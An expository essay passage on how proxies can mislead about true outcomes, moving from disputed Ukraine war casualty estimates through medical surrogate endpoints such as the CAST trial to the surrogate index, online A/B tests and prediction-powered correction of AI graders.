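Researchers who agree that Russian losses are enormous still disagree about the number of deaths. *Bloodier than Stalingrad* (Kottasová, 2026) reports that CSIS estimated about 450,000 by the middle of 2026. The journalists' estimate for September is 250,000 higher, and later fighting cannot explain the whole difference. Ukraine's claim of 54,400 Russian losses in October was a record at the time, so even by Ukraine's count Russia lost fewer than 165,000 men between July and September, including the seriously wounded.

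Estimates of the exchange ratio vary as well. President Alexander Stubb of Finland said in April that Russia had lost four times as many soldiers as Ukraine over the previous four months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Stubb reveals Russia–Ukraine war casualty ratio, exposing scale of losses* (2026). CSIS put the ratio for the first half of the year at nearly eight to one, and Ryan puts it at eleven to one for 2026 as a whole. Stubb and CSIS gave almost the same figure for Russian losses, between 30,000 and 35,000 a month, so they disagree about Ukrainian losses. Stubb's ratio implies about 8,000 a month, and CSIS's implies about 4,000.

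### Grable's challenge

Alexander Grable, a doctoral student at King's College London, argues that Ukraine has probably lost more men than Russia, contrary to the usual estimates, and is losing the war of attrition. His chapter, *Irretrievable Losses*, appears in a 2026 conference volume from Finland's National Defence University. Zuesse (2026) quotes it at length in a partisan commentary, *Finnish Defense University Study Finds Russia Likely to Win Against Ukraine*.

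Grable used the number of Russian amputees to estimate Russian deaths. He took a count of 3,200 amputees from a database and multiplied it by 11.02, the number of American soldiers killed in action in Vietnam for each amputee. This gave an estimate of 35,264 Russian deaths by the end of June 2024.

That estimate is very hard to reconcile with other evidence. Mediazona's *At least 47,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine* (2023) used inheritance records to estimate about 47,000 deaths among men under 50 by May 2023, more than a year earlier. The Rosstat records conflict with the estimate even more. If only 35,264 Russians had died by June 2024, reaching the registered total of 490,000 by September 2026 would require almost 17,000 deaths a month, compared with an average of about 1,300 before June 2024. Fighting did become deadlier, but a thirteenfold jump is implausible. The database probably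 missed most of the amputees, and because the estimate of deaths is a multiple of the number of amputees, it would be too low by the same proportion.

He also points out that, when the two armies exchange bodies, Ukraine receives more than 12 for each one Russia receives. A better explanation, given in the Czech blog post *Válka čísel na Ukrajině*, is that an advancing army holds the ground afterwards and collects the dead of both sides. Russia was advancing for most of the period, so it had many more Ukrainian bodies to return. If this is right, the ratio should be less lopsided where Ukraine has since retaken ground.

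The same post notes that Grable cites 266 hectares of cemetery near Kyiv as evidence of mass burials, although this is the planned size of a national cemetery that is still mostly empty. It also objects that wounded Ukrainians often wait hours for evacuation with a tourniquet on and so lose limbs but survive, which means a multiplier from American wars would exaggerate Ukrainian deaths. This objection does not support the higher Russian estimates, because the same delays would make Grable's multiplier too high for Russia as well.

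Grable is more convincing when he doubts the published figures for Ukraine. In February 2026 Zelensky spoke of 55,000 dead, while CSIS estimated 125,000 to 150,000 by the middle of the year, and other sources count more than 200,000 dead and missing. Ukraine has reasons to understate its losses, and no leak like Rosstat's has exposed them. But Grable also calls an estimate of 769,000 Ukrainian dead by March 2025 "not unrealistic". His evidence of heavy losses in particular companies and of growing cemeteries does not support a national total that large.

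### Is attrition working?

Gentile and Radin believe it is. They point to Russian losses, drone attacks on oil refineries and supply lines, a weakening economy, and signs of unrest among the public and the wealthy. They compare Ukraine's approach with Ulysses Grant's in the American Civil War and the Allies' in 1918, when the German army gave way after four years of heavy losses.

Russia's advance did slow, from 1,874 square miles gained in 2025 to 46 (about 120 square kilometres) in the first ten months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026). But the slowdown began before casualties rose. In the first half of 2026, Russian losses were close to the 35,000 that Ukraine had claimed for December. George Barros, an analyst at ISW, attributes the slowdown to a new campaign of drone strikes on supply routes behind the front, which deprived Russian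 troops of ammunition and made it harder to bring up men. These strikes are also a form of attrition, since they destroy equipment and supplies, but a count of dead soldiers would miss most of that damage.

Gentile and Radin acknowledge that more than 300 Russian soldiers were dying each day with little effective opposition at home. In July, CSIS concluded that neither army was close to collapse and that Putin would probably keep fighting unless the war did Russia more harm (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Claimed Russian losses then rose to more than 50,000 in both October and November. ISW linked those losses to Russia's growing use of ballistic missiles against Ukrainian cities, which it thinks is meant to force Ukraine to give in. Neither the casualty count nor the map measures the harm those missiles do.

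Ukraine wants a peace in which it survives as an independent country. Whether it gets one depends partly on how much Putin will accept and how long Ukraine can hold out, and nobody can observe either in advance. Fedorov acknowledged this when he set the goal, saying that if Ukraine reached 50,000, "we will see what will happen to the enemy".

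## Testing whether a proxy can stand in for the outcome

A general cannot fight the same campaign twice to learn whether killing more of the enemy would have ended the war sooner. Medical researchers can get closer to such a test by giving a treatment to a random half of their patients and measuring both the proxy and the outcome in everyone. Their proxies, called surrogate endpoints, are laboratory results or physical signs that a trial uses in place of how patients feel, function or survive. Medicine has the most developed methods for deciding when a surrogate is safe to use, partly because relying on one once led to patients' deaths.

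### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of death from heart complications, according to Fleming and DeMets's 1996 review, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*. Cardiologists therefore expected suppressing the extra beats to save lives. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved all three for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had run a trial to see whether patients lived longer.

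The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in June 1987. According to its registry entry, Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, doctors at 27 clinical centres first gave patients the drugs openly to find those who responded. They then randomly assigned the responders to a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate in every patient in the comparison. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, adds that patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour.

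The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989, after an average follow-up of ten months, because too many patients on the drugs were dying.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90 per cent on the drugs and 95 per cent on placebo. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected two deaths in a year instead of one, too small a difference to notice. The same doctor could see on every heart tracing that the drug was suppressing the arrhythmia. Moricizine stayed in the trial until August 1991, when excess deaths ended that part too.

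The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people. Extra beats still predicted which patients were likely to die, but they did not predict how suppressing them with a drug would affect the risk of death. Fleming and DeMets found a similar conflict with quinidine, an older drug for a different irregular rhythm. In six pooled trials, quinidine kept 50 per cent of patients in normal rhythm for a year, against 25 per cent without it, but raised the death rate from 0.8 to 2.9 per cent.

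### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measurement qualifies only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs set out the conditions in symbols in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (1998). Z is the treatment a patient receives, S is the surrogate, T is the true outcome, and f(T | Z) is the distribution of outcomes among patients who receive treatment Z.

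- The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T)
- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S)
- The surrogate predicts the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T)
- The surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

A correlation between surrogate and outcome within patients shows only that the surrogate predicts the outcome. Fully capturing a treatment's effect is a much stricter condition, which requires that patients with the same surrogate result have the same prospects whichever treatment they received. A drug that calms the heartbeat but also damages the heart fails this condition, because patients whose heartbeat is calm because of the drug die more often than patients whose heartbeat is calm without it.

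It is also hard to prove that a proxy captures a treatment's full effect on the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs studied a trial of interferon-alpha for macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision. The outcome was whether a patient had lost at least three lines on a sight chart after a year, and the proposed surrogate was a loss of at least two lines after six months. Interferon turned out to be harmful. Of the patients who took it, 54 per cent lost at least three lines, compared with 38 per cent on placebo.

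| Sight at six months | Treatment | Patients | Lost three lines by one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost fewer than two lines | Placebo | 65 | 9 (14%) |
| Lost fewer than two lines | Interferon | 40 | 9 (22.5%) |
| Lost two lines or more | Placebo | 38 | 30 (79%) |
| Lost two lines or more | Interferon | 47 | 38 (81%) |

Sight at six months predicted sight at a year very well. Buyse and Molenberghs found no significant treatment effect among patients with similar sight at six months, so they counted the surrogate as meeting all the conditions. But among patients who still saw well at six months, the interferon group did nearly 9 points worse. With so few patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap runs from about 7 points in favour of interferon to 24 points against it. Failing to find a leftover effect in such data does not show that none exists. Statisticians have tried to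 estimate what share of a treatment's effect passes through the surrogate, but Buyse and Molenberghs showed that this works only if the effect on the outcome is overwhelming, which is rare.

### Routes that bypass the surrogate

Fleming and DeMets used causal diagrams to show how a surrogate can fail. In the ideal case, both the disease and the treatment affect patients only through the surrogate.

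| Situation | Causal routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal surrogate | treatment → surrogate → outcome | None is perfect |
| The surrogate is a by-product of the disease | disease → surrogate, and separately disease → outcome | Cooling a feverish patient does not cure the infection |
| The disease has other routes that the treatment leaves alone | treatment → surrogate → outcome, and disease → outcome | A drug shrinks the main tumour but not the cancer that has spread |
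| The treatment works by a route the surrogate misses | treatment → outcome | Interferon-gamma for an inherited immune disorder |
| The treatment has unintended effects | treatment → surrogate → outcome, and treatment → side effect → outcome | Fluoride for brittle bones |

A trial of interferon-gamma for chronic granulomatous disease shows that a poor surrogate can also hide a benefit. Children with the disease get dangerous infections because their immune cells swallow bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers hoped the drug would help the cells kill bacteria, and first planned a short trial to measure only whether it did so. They then lengthened the trial to count infections. Serious infections fell by 70 per cent, with no detectable change in the cells' ability to kill bacteria, so the short trial would have led them to discard an effective drug.

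In a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35 per cent, but the women taking it had 163 new spinal fractures against 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere against 24. The treatment had apparently also made their bones more brittle. Fleming and DeMets consider unintended effects like this the most likely reason for most proxy failures, though they admit that explaining a particular failure is guesswork even afterwards. These failures are medical examples of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

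Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give two further reasons why a correlation within patients can mislead. First, patients with a mild form of a disease tend to do well on both the surrogate and the outcome, which produces a correlation even if neither affects the other. Second, doctors react to the surrogate. Some women with breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery, and if the surgeon finds cancer remaining, the doctor may prescribe more aggressive treatment afterwards. A weaker first drug leaves more women with remaining cancer, so more of them get the extra treatment, and survival in their group may catch up with survival among women given a stronger first drug.

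In 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, women whose cancer had disappeared by the time of surgery later relapsed, died or had similar events at less than half the rate of other women. But a drug's effect on whether tumours disappeared explained only 3 per cent of the variation between trials in its effect on those events.

### Comparing effects across trials

That 3 per cent figure comes from trial-level validation, which tests whether treatments with a bigger effect on the surrogate also have a bigger effect on the outcome. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes plotting each randomised trial as a point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. The evaluator then fits a line through the points and calculates R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for, which ranges from 0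 to 1.

Suppose six trials of cancer drugs had the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Trial | Reduction in the rate of tumour growth or death | Reduction in the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 3% |
| B | 10% | −1% |
| C | 20% | 11% |
| D | 30% | 20% |
| E | 40% | 16% |
| F | 50% | 26% |

The best-fitting line is

reduction in death rate = 0.5 × reduction in rate of tumour growth or death

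and R² is 0.83. If a new drug achieves a 20 per cent reduction on the surrogate, the line predicts a 10 per cent reduction in deaths. But the six trials are scattered around the line, and the 95 per cent prediction interval for the new drug runs from a 4 per cent increase in deaths to a 24 per cent reduction. For a drug that achieves 30 per cent on the surrogate, the interval is a reduction of between 1 and 29 per cent. The interval first excludes zero at about 28 per cent. Statisticians call this figure the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit.

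The threshold is often more useful than R², because R² measures how closely the points follow a line, not where the line lies. If every figure in the right-hand column were 20 points lower, R² would still be 0.83, but the line would predict that a drug with a 30 per cent effect on the surrogate increases deaths by 5 per cent.

Real analyses give large trials more weight and allow for the error in each trial's results. The new trial's error matters too, so a small trial has to show a stronger effect on the surrogate than a large one. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* (2025) expressed thresholds as hazard ratios, which divide the rate of an event on the new treatment by the rate on the old one. With relapse or death as the surrogate, a large trial needed a hazard ratio of 0.66, or a 34 per cent lower rate, to predict longer survival, while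 a small trial needed 0.46.

A single trial can rarely settle whether a surrogate is valid. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) simulated cancer screening trials in which a fall in advanced cancers led to fewer deaths. The trials detected the fall in advanced cancers 76 per cent of the time but the fall in deaths only 37 per cent. Even when the surrogate is valid, then, a trial would often find fewer advanced cancers but no significant fall in deaths. A British ovarian cancer trial had this result, which is not proof that the surrogate is bad, although some people cite it as such.

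Evaluators often don't test how well a proxy predicts the outcome. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) examined 18 cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals relied on 37 surrogates but quantified the relation with the final outcome for only two. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (2020) found that only four studies reported a threshold, and that no study had tested its equation for predicting survival or tumour progression on trials outside the original set.

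### The surrogate paradox

CAST is the standard example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, better surrogate values go with better outcomes, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. An invented example shows how all three can be true. Two groups of 1,000 heart patients differ only in whether they take a drug.

| Heartbeat | Without the drug | With the drug |
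|---|---|---|
| Calm | 200 patients, 4 die (2%) | 900 patients, 72 die (8%) |
| Irregular | 800 patients, 40 die (5%) | 100 patients, 12 die (12%) |
| All | 1,000 patients, 44 die (4.4%) | 1,000 patients, 84 die (8.4%) |

The drug gives 700 more people a calm heartbeat, but it also poisons the heart, which raises the risk of death for everyone who takes it by more than the calmer rhythm could lower it. In both groups, people with calm heartbeats are less likely to die, so a researcher who studied either group alone would conclude that a calm heartbeat protects patients.

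The paradox can arise without any side effect. A drug might improve the surrogate in most patients, whose survival depends little on it, and worsen it in the few whose survival depends on it heavily. The average surrogate result would then improve while deaths rose. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* warns that the usual statistical tests of a surrogate cannot fully rule the paradox out. Comparing trials gives some protection, because harmful drugs of the same kind would lower the benefit predicted from the surrogate, but not against a harm that only the new drug causes.

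### HIV: from CD4 counts to viral load

HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and patients with few of them are more likely to develop AIDS. In the early 1990s researchers hoped to judge drugs by whether they raised the CD4 count. Fleming and DeMets looked at 16 large trials and found that the count improved significantly in seven of the eight where treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it didn't. A rise in the count therefore predicted benefit little better than chance. In the Concorde trial of 1,749 people without symptoms, immediate treatment with the drug zidovudine kept CD4 counts higher than delayed treatment did. But the two groups progressed to AIDS-related illness or death at almost the same rate, and 95 people died in the immediate group against 76 in the delayed group.

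Viral load, the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood, was a much better proxy. FDA guidance describes analyses of more than 5,000 patients in multiple trials, in which larger early falls in viral load were associated with a lower risk of progression and death across many kinds of patient. In July 1997, an FDA advisory committee met to consider approving drugs based on changes in viral load. Combination therapy had by then made AIDS-related illness much rarer, and the agency concluded that trials measuring illness and death were neither necessary nor feasible for every new drug. A presentation for the Forum for Collaborative HIV Research claimed that no other surrogate in drug development had been confirmed so rigorously, and *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* (2026) still lists viral suppression among the accepted surrogates.

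An early fall in viral load can be good evidence that an HIV drug helps without accurately predicting how much. Babiker, Breckenridge and colleagues (2000), in *Human immunodeficiency virus type 1 RNA level and CD4 count*, pooled data on 13,045 people from 16 trials of an older class of HIV drugs. Treatments that lowered viral load more over the first weeks tended to delay AIDS and death. But two pairs of treatments could differ by the same amount in viral load and by different amounts in clinical benefit. When the analysis included changes in both viral load and CD4 count, only the change in CD4 count remained a significant predictor.

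Viral load probably works as a proxy because the virus causes the disease and the drugs stop it from multiplying, which is close to the ideal causal diagram. But the drugs can also do harm in ways that viral load does not always measure. In *Virologic and regimen termination surrogate end points in AIDS clinical trials*, Gilbert, DeGruttola and colleagues (2001) pointed to toxic effects and to drug resistance that limits a patient's future treatment options.

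### Progression-free survival in cancer

Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. It gives results sooner than overall survival, the time until death from any cause, and many cancer trials use it as their main measure. How well it predicts overall survival varies widely.

Buyse and colleagues report the widest gap in R², in advanced colorectal cancer. Ten early trials of fluorouracil-based drugs, with 1,744 patients, gave an R² of 0.98. A later analysis of 22 trials, with 16,762 patients, gave 0.46. Three newer analyses gave values between these two: *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (2024); *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (2026), on advanced prostate cancer; and *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* (2026),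 on surgery, radiation and similar treatment of cancers that have spread to only a few places.

| Cancer and treatment | R² | Hazard ratio for progression needed to predict longer survival |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal, early trials | 0.98 | not reported |
| Colorectal, later trials | 0.46 | not reported |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, first treatment | 0.56 | not reported |
| Prostate, first treatment of advanced disease | 0.65 or 0.78, depending on the method | 0.83 |
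| Cancers with limited spread | 0.64 | 0.79 |

These estimates are imprecise. The prostate analysis used ten trials, and its confidence interval for the higher R² runs from 0.53 to 0.90. Cancer surrogates in general are weaker. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which 52 per cent of the surrogates used in trials had a correlation of 0.7 or less with the effect on survival, equivalent to an R² below 0.5. Only 23 per cent reached a correlation of 0.85.

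In colorectal cancer, progression-free survival may have become a weaker predictor of overall survival partly because of a problem with the outcome measure. In the early trials, doctors had little to offer once the cancer grew again. Later patients could go on to other effective drugs, so their survival depended on all their treatments, not only the one under test. If patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, a drug that prolongs life may show little effect on survival. A low R² then means that progression-free survival poorly predicts the trial's survival result, which may itself be a poor measure of what the drug does.

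Other cancer surrogates can work well. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, survival without relapse had a trial-level R² of 0.85 with overall survival across eight trials and 21,480 patients. About 20 per cent of patients had relapsed or died after six years, but it took 13 years for 20 per cent to die, so a trial measuring survival without relapse could finish in roughly half the time.

### Why validation may not carry over

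Prentice's definition involves the treatment as well as the surrogate and the outcome, so a surrogate is valid only for a particular kind of treatment. For example, Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and mostly older drugs, which lowered cholesterol by 10 per cent on average. Deaths from heart disease fell by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and total deaths rose by 1 per cent. A Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, one of the newer statins, then lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and total deaths by 30 per cent. An evaluator who relied on the older trials would have dismissed cholesterol as a surrogate and might have rejected simvastatin, while one who relied on the Scandinavian trial might have approved the older drugs.

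The evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate is stronger. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets accepted it in trials of low-dose diuretics but not of newer classes of drug, which regulators in many countries were approving because they lowered blood pressure. Manyara and colleagues cite a later analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger falls in blood pressure went with proportionally fewer strokes, heart failures and deaths. The size of the benefit varied between drug classes for particular diseases. Manyara and colleagues caution that this evidence does not establish blood pressure as a surrogate in trials of renal denervation, which destroys nerves supplying the kidneys, because the procedure lowers blood pressure by a different mechanism.

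Evidence against a treatment can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions. The trial had not studied those patients, so it cannot show whether flecainide is safe for them.

Validating a surrogate for a new class of treatment requires trials that follow patients taking those treatments until the outcome occurs. No such trials exist yet for the first drug with a new mechanism, so that drug gains the least from a surrogate. Its unintended effects are also the hardest to foresee.

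## Correcting a proxy with a small amount of outcome data

An evaluator who has some outcome data can use it to learn how a proxy relates to the outcome, and then estimate the outcome from the proxy. Economists do this with the surrogate index when the outcome takes years to arrive. Statisticians use prediction-powered inference when people can measure the outcome now, but only in a few cases.

### The surrogate index

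Suppose a school district randomly assigns some pupils to smaller classes and wants to know how many more of them will graduate from high school. It has their maths and reading scores, but they won't reach graduation age for years. It also has records of older pupils, with their scores at the same age and whether they graduated. In these records, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.4-point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.6-point higher chance. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on graduation is

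0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points

Athey, Chetty and colleagues developed the general method in *The Surrogate Index* (2025, first circulated in 2019). The evaluator uses older records to predict each person's outcome from several short-term measures and background characteristics. That prediction is the surrogate index. The estimated treatment effect is the difference in the average index between treated and untreated people in the experiment.

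The estimate is right if three assumptions hold. Assignment to treatment must be random, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics. The short-term measures must predict the outcome the same way in the experiment as in the older records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Above all, the treatment must work only through the short-term measures, and nothing unmeasured may influence both those measures and the outcome. This is the strictest of Prentice's conditions for a surrogate. Smaller classes would violate it if they also made children more persistent, which could help them graduate without raising their test scores.

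Unmeasured influences can make the index too optimistic, as mild disease can for a medical surrogate. People with more free time tend to watch more videos and keep their subscriptions, so a streaming company relying on past records would overestimate how much getting people to watch more improves retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such influences can even produce the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

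Athey and colleagues recommend combining several measures, because a treatment is less likely to affect the outcome in a way that all of them miss. For example, people who click on an informative advertisement are often interested in buying, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who aren't, so an index based on clicks alone would overestimate the sales from clickbait. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error.

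An evaluator who is still waiting for the outcome cannot test these assumptions with the data at hand. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on an experiment whose long-term results they already had.

### The California job-training test

Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) was a California program that helped welfare recipients find work. In a trial in Riverside County in the late 1980s, 4,405 people entered the program and 1,040 were in a control group. Researchers followed both groups for nine years, or 36 quarters. The program raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

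Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to estimate them from early data. They fitted the index to data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in the program. The short-term measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt.

| Early data used | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index estimate of the 36-quarter effect |
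|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 quarters | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Riverside's staff urged people to take any job they could find. The effect on employment was large at first, then faded. An evaluator who expected the average effect of the first six quarters to last would have predicted 11.7 points, almost double the true figure. The index gave 6.1 points, because early employment in the other counties only partly predicted later employment. For quarterly earnings, the index gave $239 using six quarters of data, while simple extrapolation gave $327. The measured effect was $249.

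The index was also more precise, because it discards variation in the outcome that the early measures don't predict. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, was 0.6 points at six quarters, compared with 1.2 for the nine-year measurement. The paper's abstract reports a smaller reduction, of 35 per cent. But the standard error doesn't include any bias from a false assumption.

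The close match at six quarters is probably partly due to luck. The index should reproduce the measured effect exactly when it uses all 36 quarters, yet the published estimate is 5.8. An evaluator who had stopped after one quarter would have reported only about a sixth of the true effect. It took nine years of data to establish that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that later evaluators would know how much early data a given kind of program needs.

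With the hidden results restored, they could also test the assumptions. Among people with the same record after three quarters, being in the program still predicted 2.4 points more employment, so the early measures did not yet capture its whole effect. By six quarters the difference was 0.4 points, well within chance. But comparability failed, because people in Riverside ended up with employment 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same six-quarter record and background, a gap of three standard errors. A gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when the treated and control groups are compared, but one that is larger for people with good early records would bias the estimate, since the program produced more of those.

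Without the assumptions, the early data leave the program's effect very uncertain. If the program could also have affected employment in ways the measures missed, its effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4 points. If only comparability is in doubt, the range is −7.6 to 19.4. The conditions were also favourable because the other counties ran the same state program in the same years, although their residents differed in ethnicity and work history.

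### Choosing proxies in online experiments

Online companies test changes by showing them to a random group of users, a method called A/B testing. Most of these tests last two weeks or less, but the companies want to know whether users will stay for months or years.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how often an index would have changed decisions at Netflix. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its average over 63 days, then compared the resulting verdict with the one from the full period. The two agreed about 95 per cent of the time. That figure overstates how well the index works, because about 79 per cent of the 63-day results were not significant, and a rule that never found any effect would have agreed with all of those. The launch results are more informative. Of the changes Netflix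 would have launched using the index, 79 per cent had a significant benefit at 63 days. Those launches would have included 65 per cent of all the changes with such a benefit and none that were significantly harmful at 63 days.

Missing a third of the improvements may be acceptable if shorter tests let Netflix run more of them. Netflix would need about 1.54 times as many tests (1/0.65) to find the same number of improvements, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. But the outcome was fairly easy to predict with the index, because the first 14 days made up 22 per cent of it and two months is a short time for a subscription.

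*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities concluded at a workshop. Most thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, the early value of the outcome itself. They distrusted complicated indices because nobody could explain to managers why an index had moved.

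The exceptions often involved the quality of content. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but up after three months. Facebook switched off some of its quality signals, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, a test lasting a few weeks would have made the worse version look better.

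An index can also stop working because people act on it. One participant described a company that finds from past experiments that engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days. A team then sends users a notification every seven days, which raises 7-day engagement without giving users a reason to stay. As Goodhart's law would predict, the old relationship no longer holds, and the index overstates the benefit.

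Most participants preferred to learn the relation between proxy and outcome from past experiments, because ordinary user records mix the effects of a product with differences between users. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how researchers at Netflix compared a new combination of metrics with the existing one on 123 past tests. Netflix adopted the new combination and had computed it for 257 tests by the time the paper was written.

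Past experiments can also mislead, because chance may put slightly keener users in one group, which then scores higher on both the proxy and the outcome. Across many experiments with small true effects, this produces a strong relation between the two even if none of the changes had any effect. To detect the problem, Sigerson and colleagues suggest shuffling the group labels at random and checking whether the relation persists. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. The true effect is the same in both halves, but the chance differences are independent. The company still needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many companies have too few.

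A proxy can also track the outcome on average but move in the opposite direction for some groups of users. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes an automatic check for such groups, because a company that looked only at the average could launch a change that harms many people.

### Prediction-powered inference

The surrogate index uses outcome data from other people or other experiments. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that instead uses outcomes measured in a small random sample of the cases the evaluator wants to know about. The evaluator averages the proxy over a large sample, then subtracts the proxy's average error in the small sample, where both the proxy and the outcome are measured. The method makes no assumption about how good the proxy is.

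Suppose an AI developer wants to know what share of a model's outputs are acceptable. An automatic grader, often another AI model, passes 60 per cent of 1,000 outputs. On 100 other outputs from the same model, the grader passes 62 and human reviewers pass 50. Every disagreement is a false pass, so the grader is too generous by 12 points on average, and the corrected rate is

60% − (62% − 50%) = 48%

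With n outputs in the small sample and N in the large one, the standard error is

√(variance of the grader's errors / n + variance of its grades / N)

The errors have a variance of 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106, and the grades have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore √(0.106/100 + 0.24/1,000), or about 3.6 points. Human review of the 100 outputs alone would give 50 per cent with a standard error of 5 points, and matching the precision of the corrected estimate would take about 190 human reviews. The uncorrected grader has a standard error of only 1.5 points, but its estimate is 12 points too high.

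Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of human reviews. Another 100 reviews would reduce the standard error from 3.6 to 2.8 points, while grading a million outputs instead of 1,000 would reduce it only to 3.2.

The gain disappears if the grader and the reviewers often disagree. Suppose the 100 outputs contain 26 false passes and 4 false fails, and the grader passes 70 per cent of the large sample. The grader then passes 72 of the 100, and the corrected rate is still 48 per cent. But the errors now have a variance of about 0.25, as large as that of the human verdicts. The standard error is 5.2 points, slightly larger than it would be using the human verdicts alone.

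Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on the large sample − grader's rate on the small sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses the human reviews alone. The evaluator calculates the best weight from the data, and the weight is low when the grader agrees poorly with the human reviewers.

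| | 12 false passes | 26 false passes, 4 false fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, human review alone | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Standard error, original correction | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Best weight on the grader | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Standard error with that weight | 3.3 | 4.5 |

The correction works better when the proxy's errors vary less from case to case. If an essay grader always gave 10 marks too many, the correction would remove its error completely.

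Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on six scientific datasets that already had reliable measurements, hiding most of the measurements. To establish that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with an image classifier and 449 without it. Across the six problems, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15 to 60 per cent. Treating the predictions as true measurements gave a confidence interval that missed the right answer every time.

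### Keeping an automatic grader calibrated

Developers increasingly use language models as graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that these models tend to give similar judgements and avoid extreme grades. Grading more outputs does not remove that bias, so the evaluator needs human reviews to correct it. The reviewers must be able to recognise the outcome. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers to review code that had passed automatic tests.

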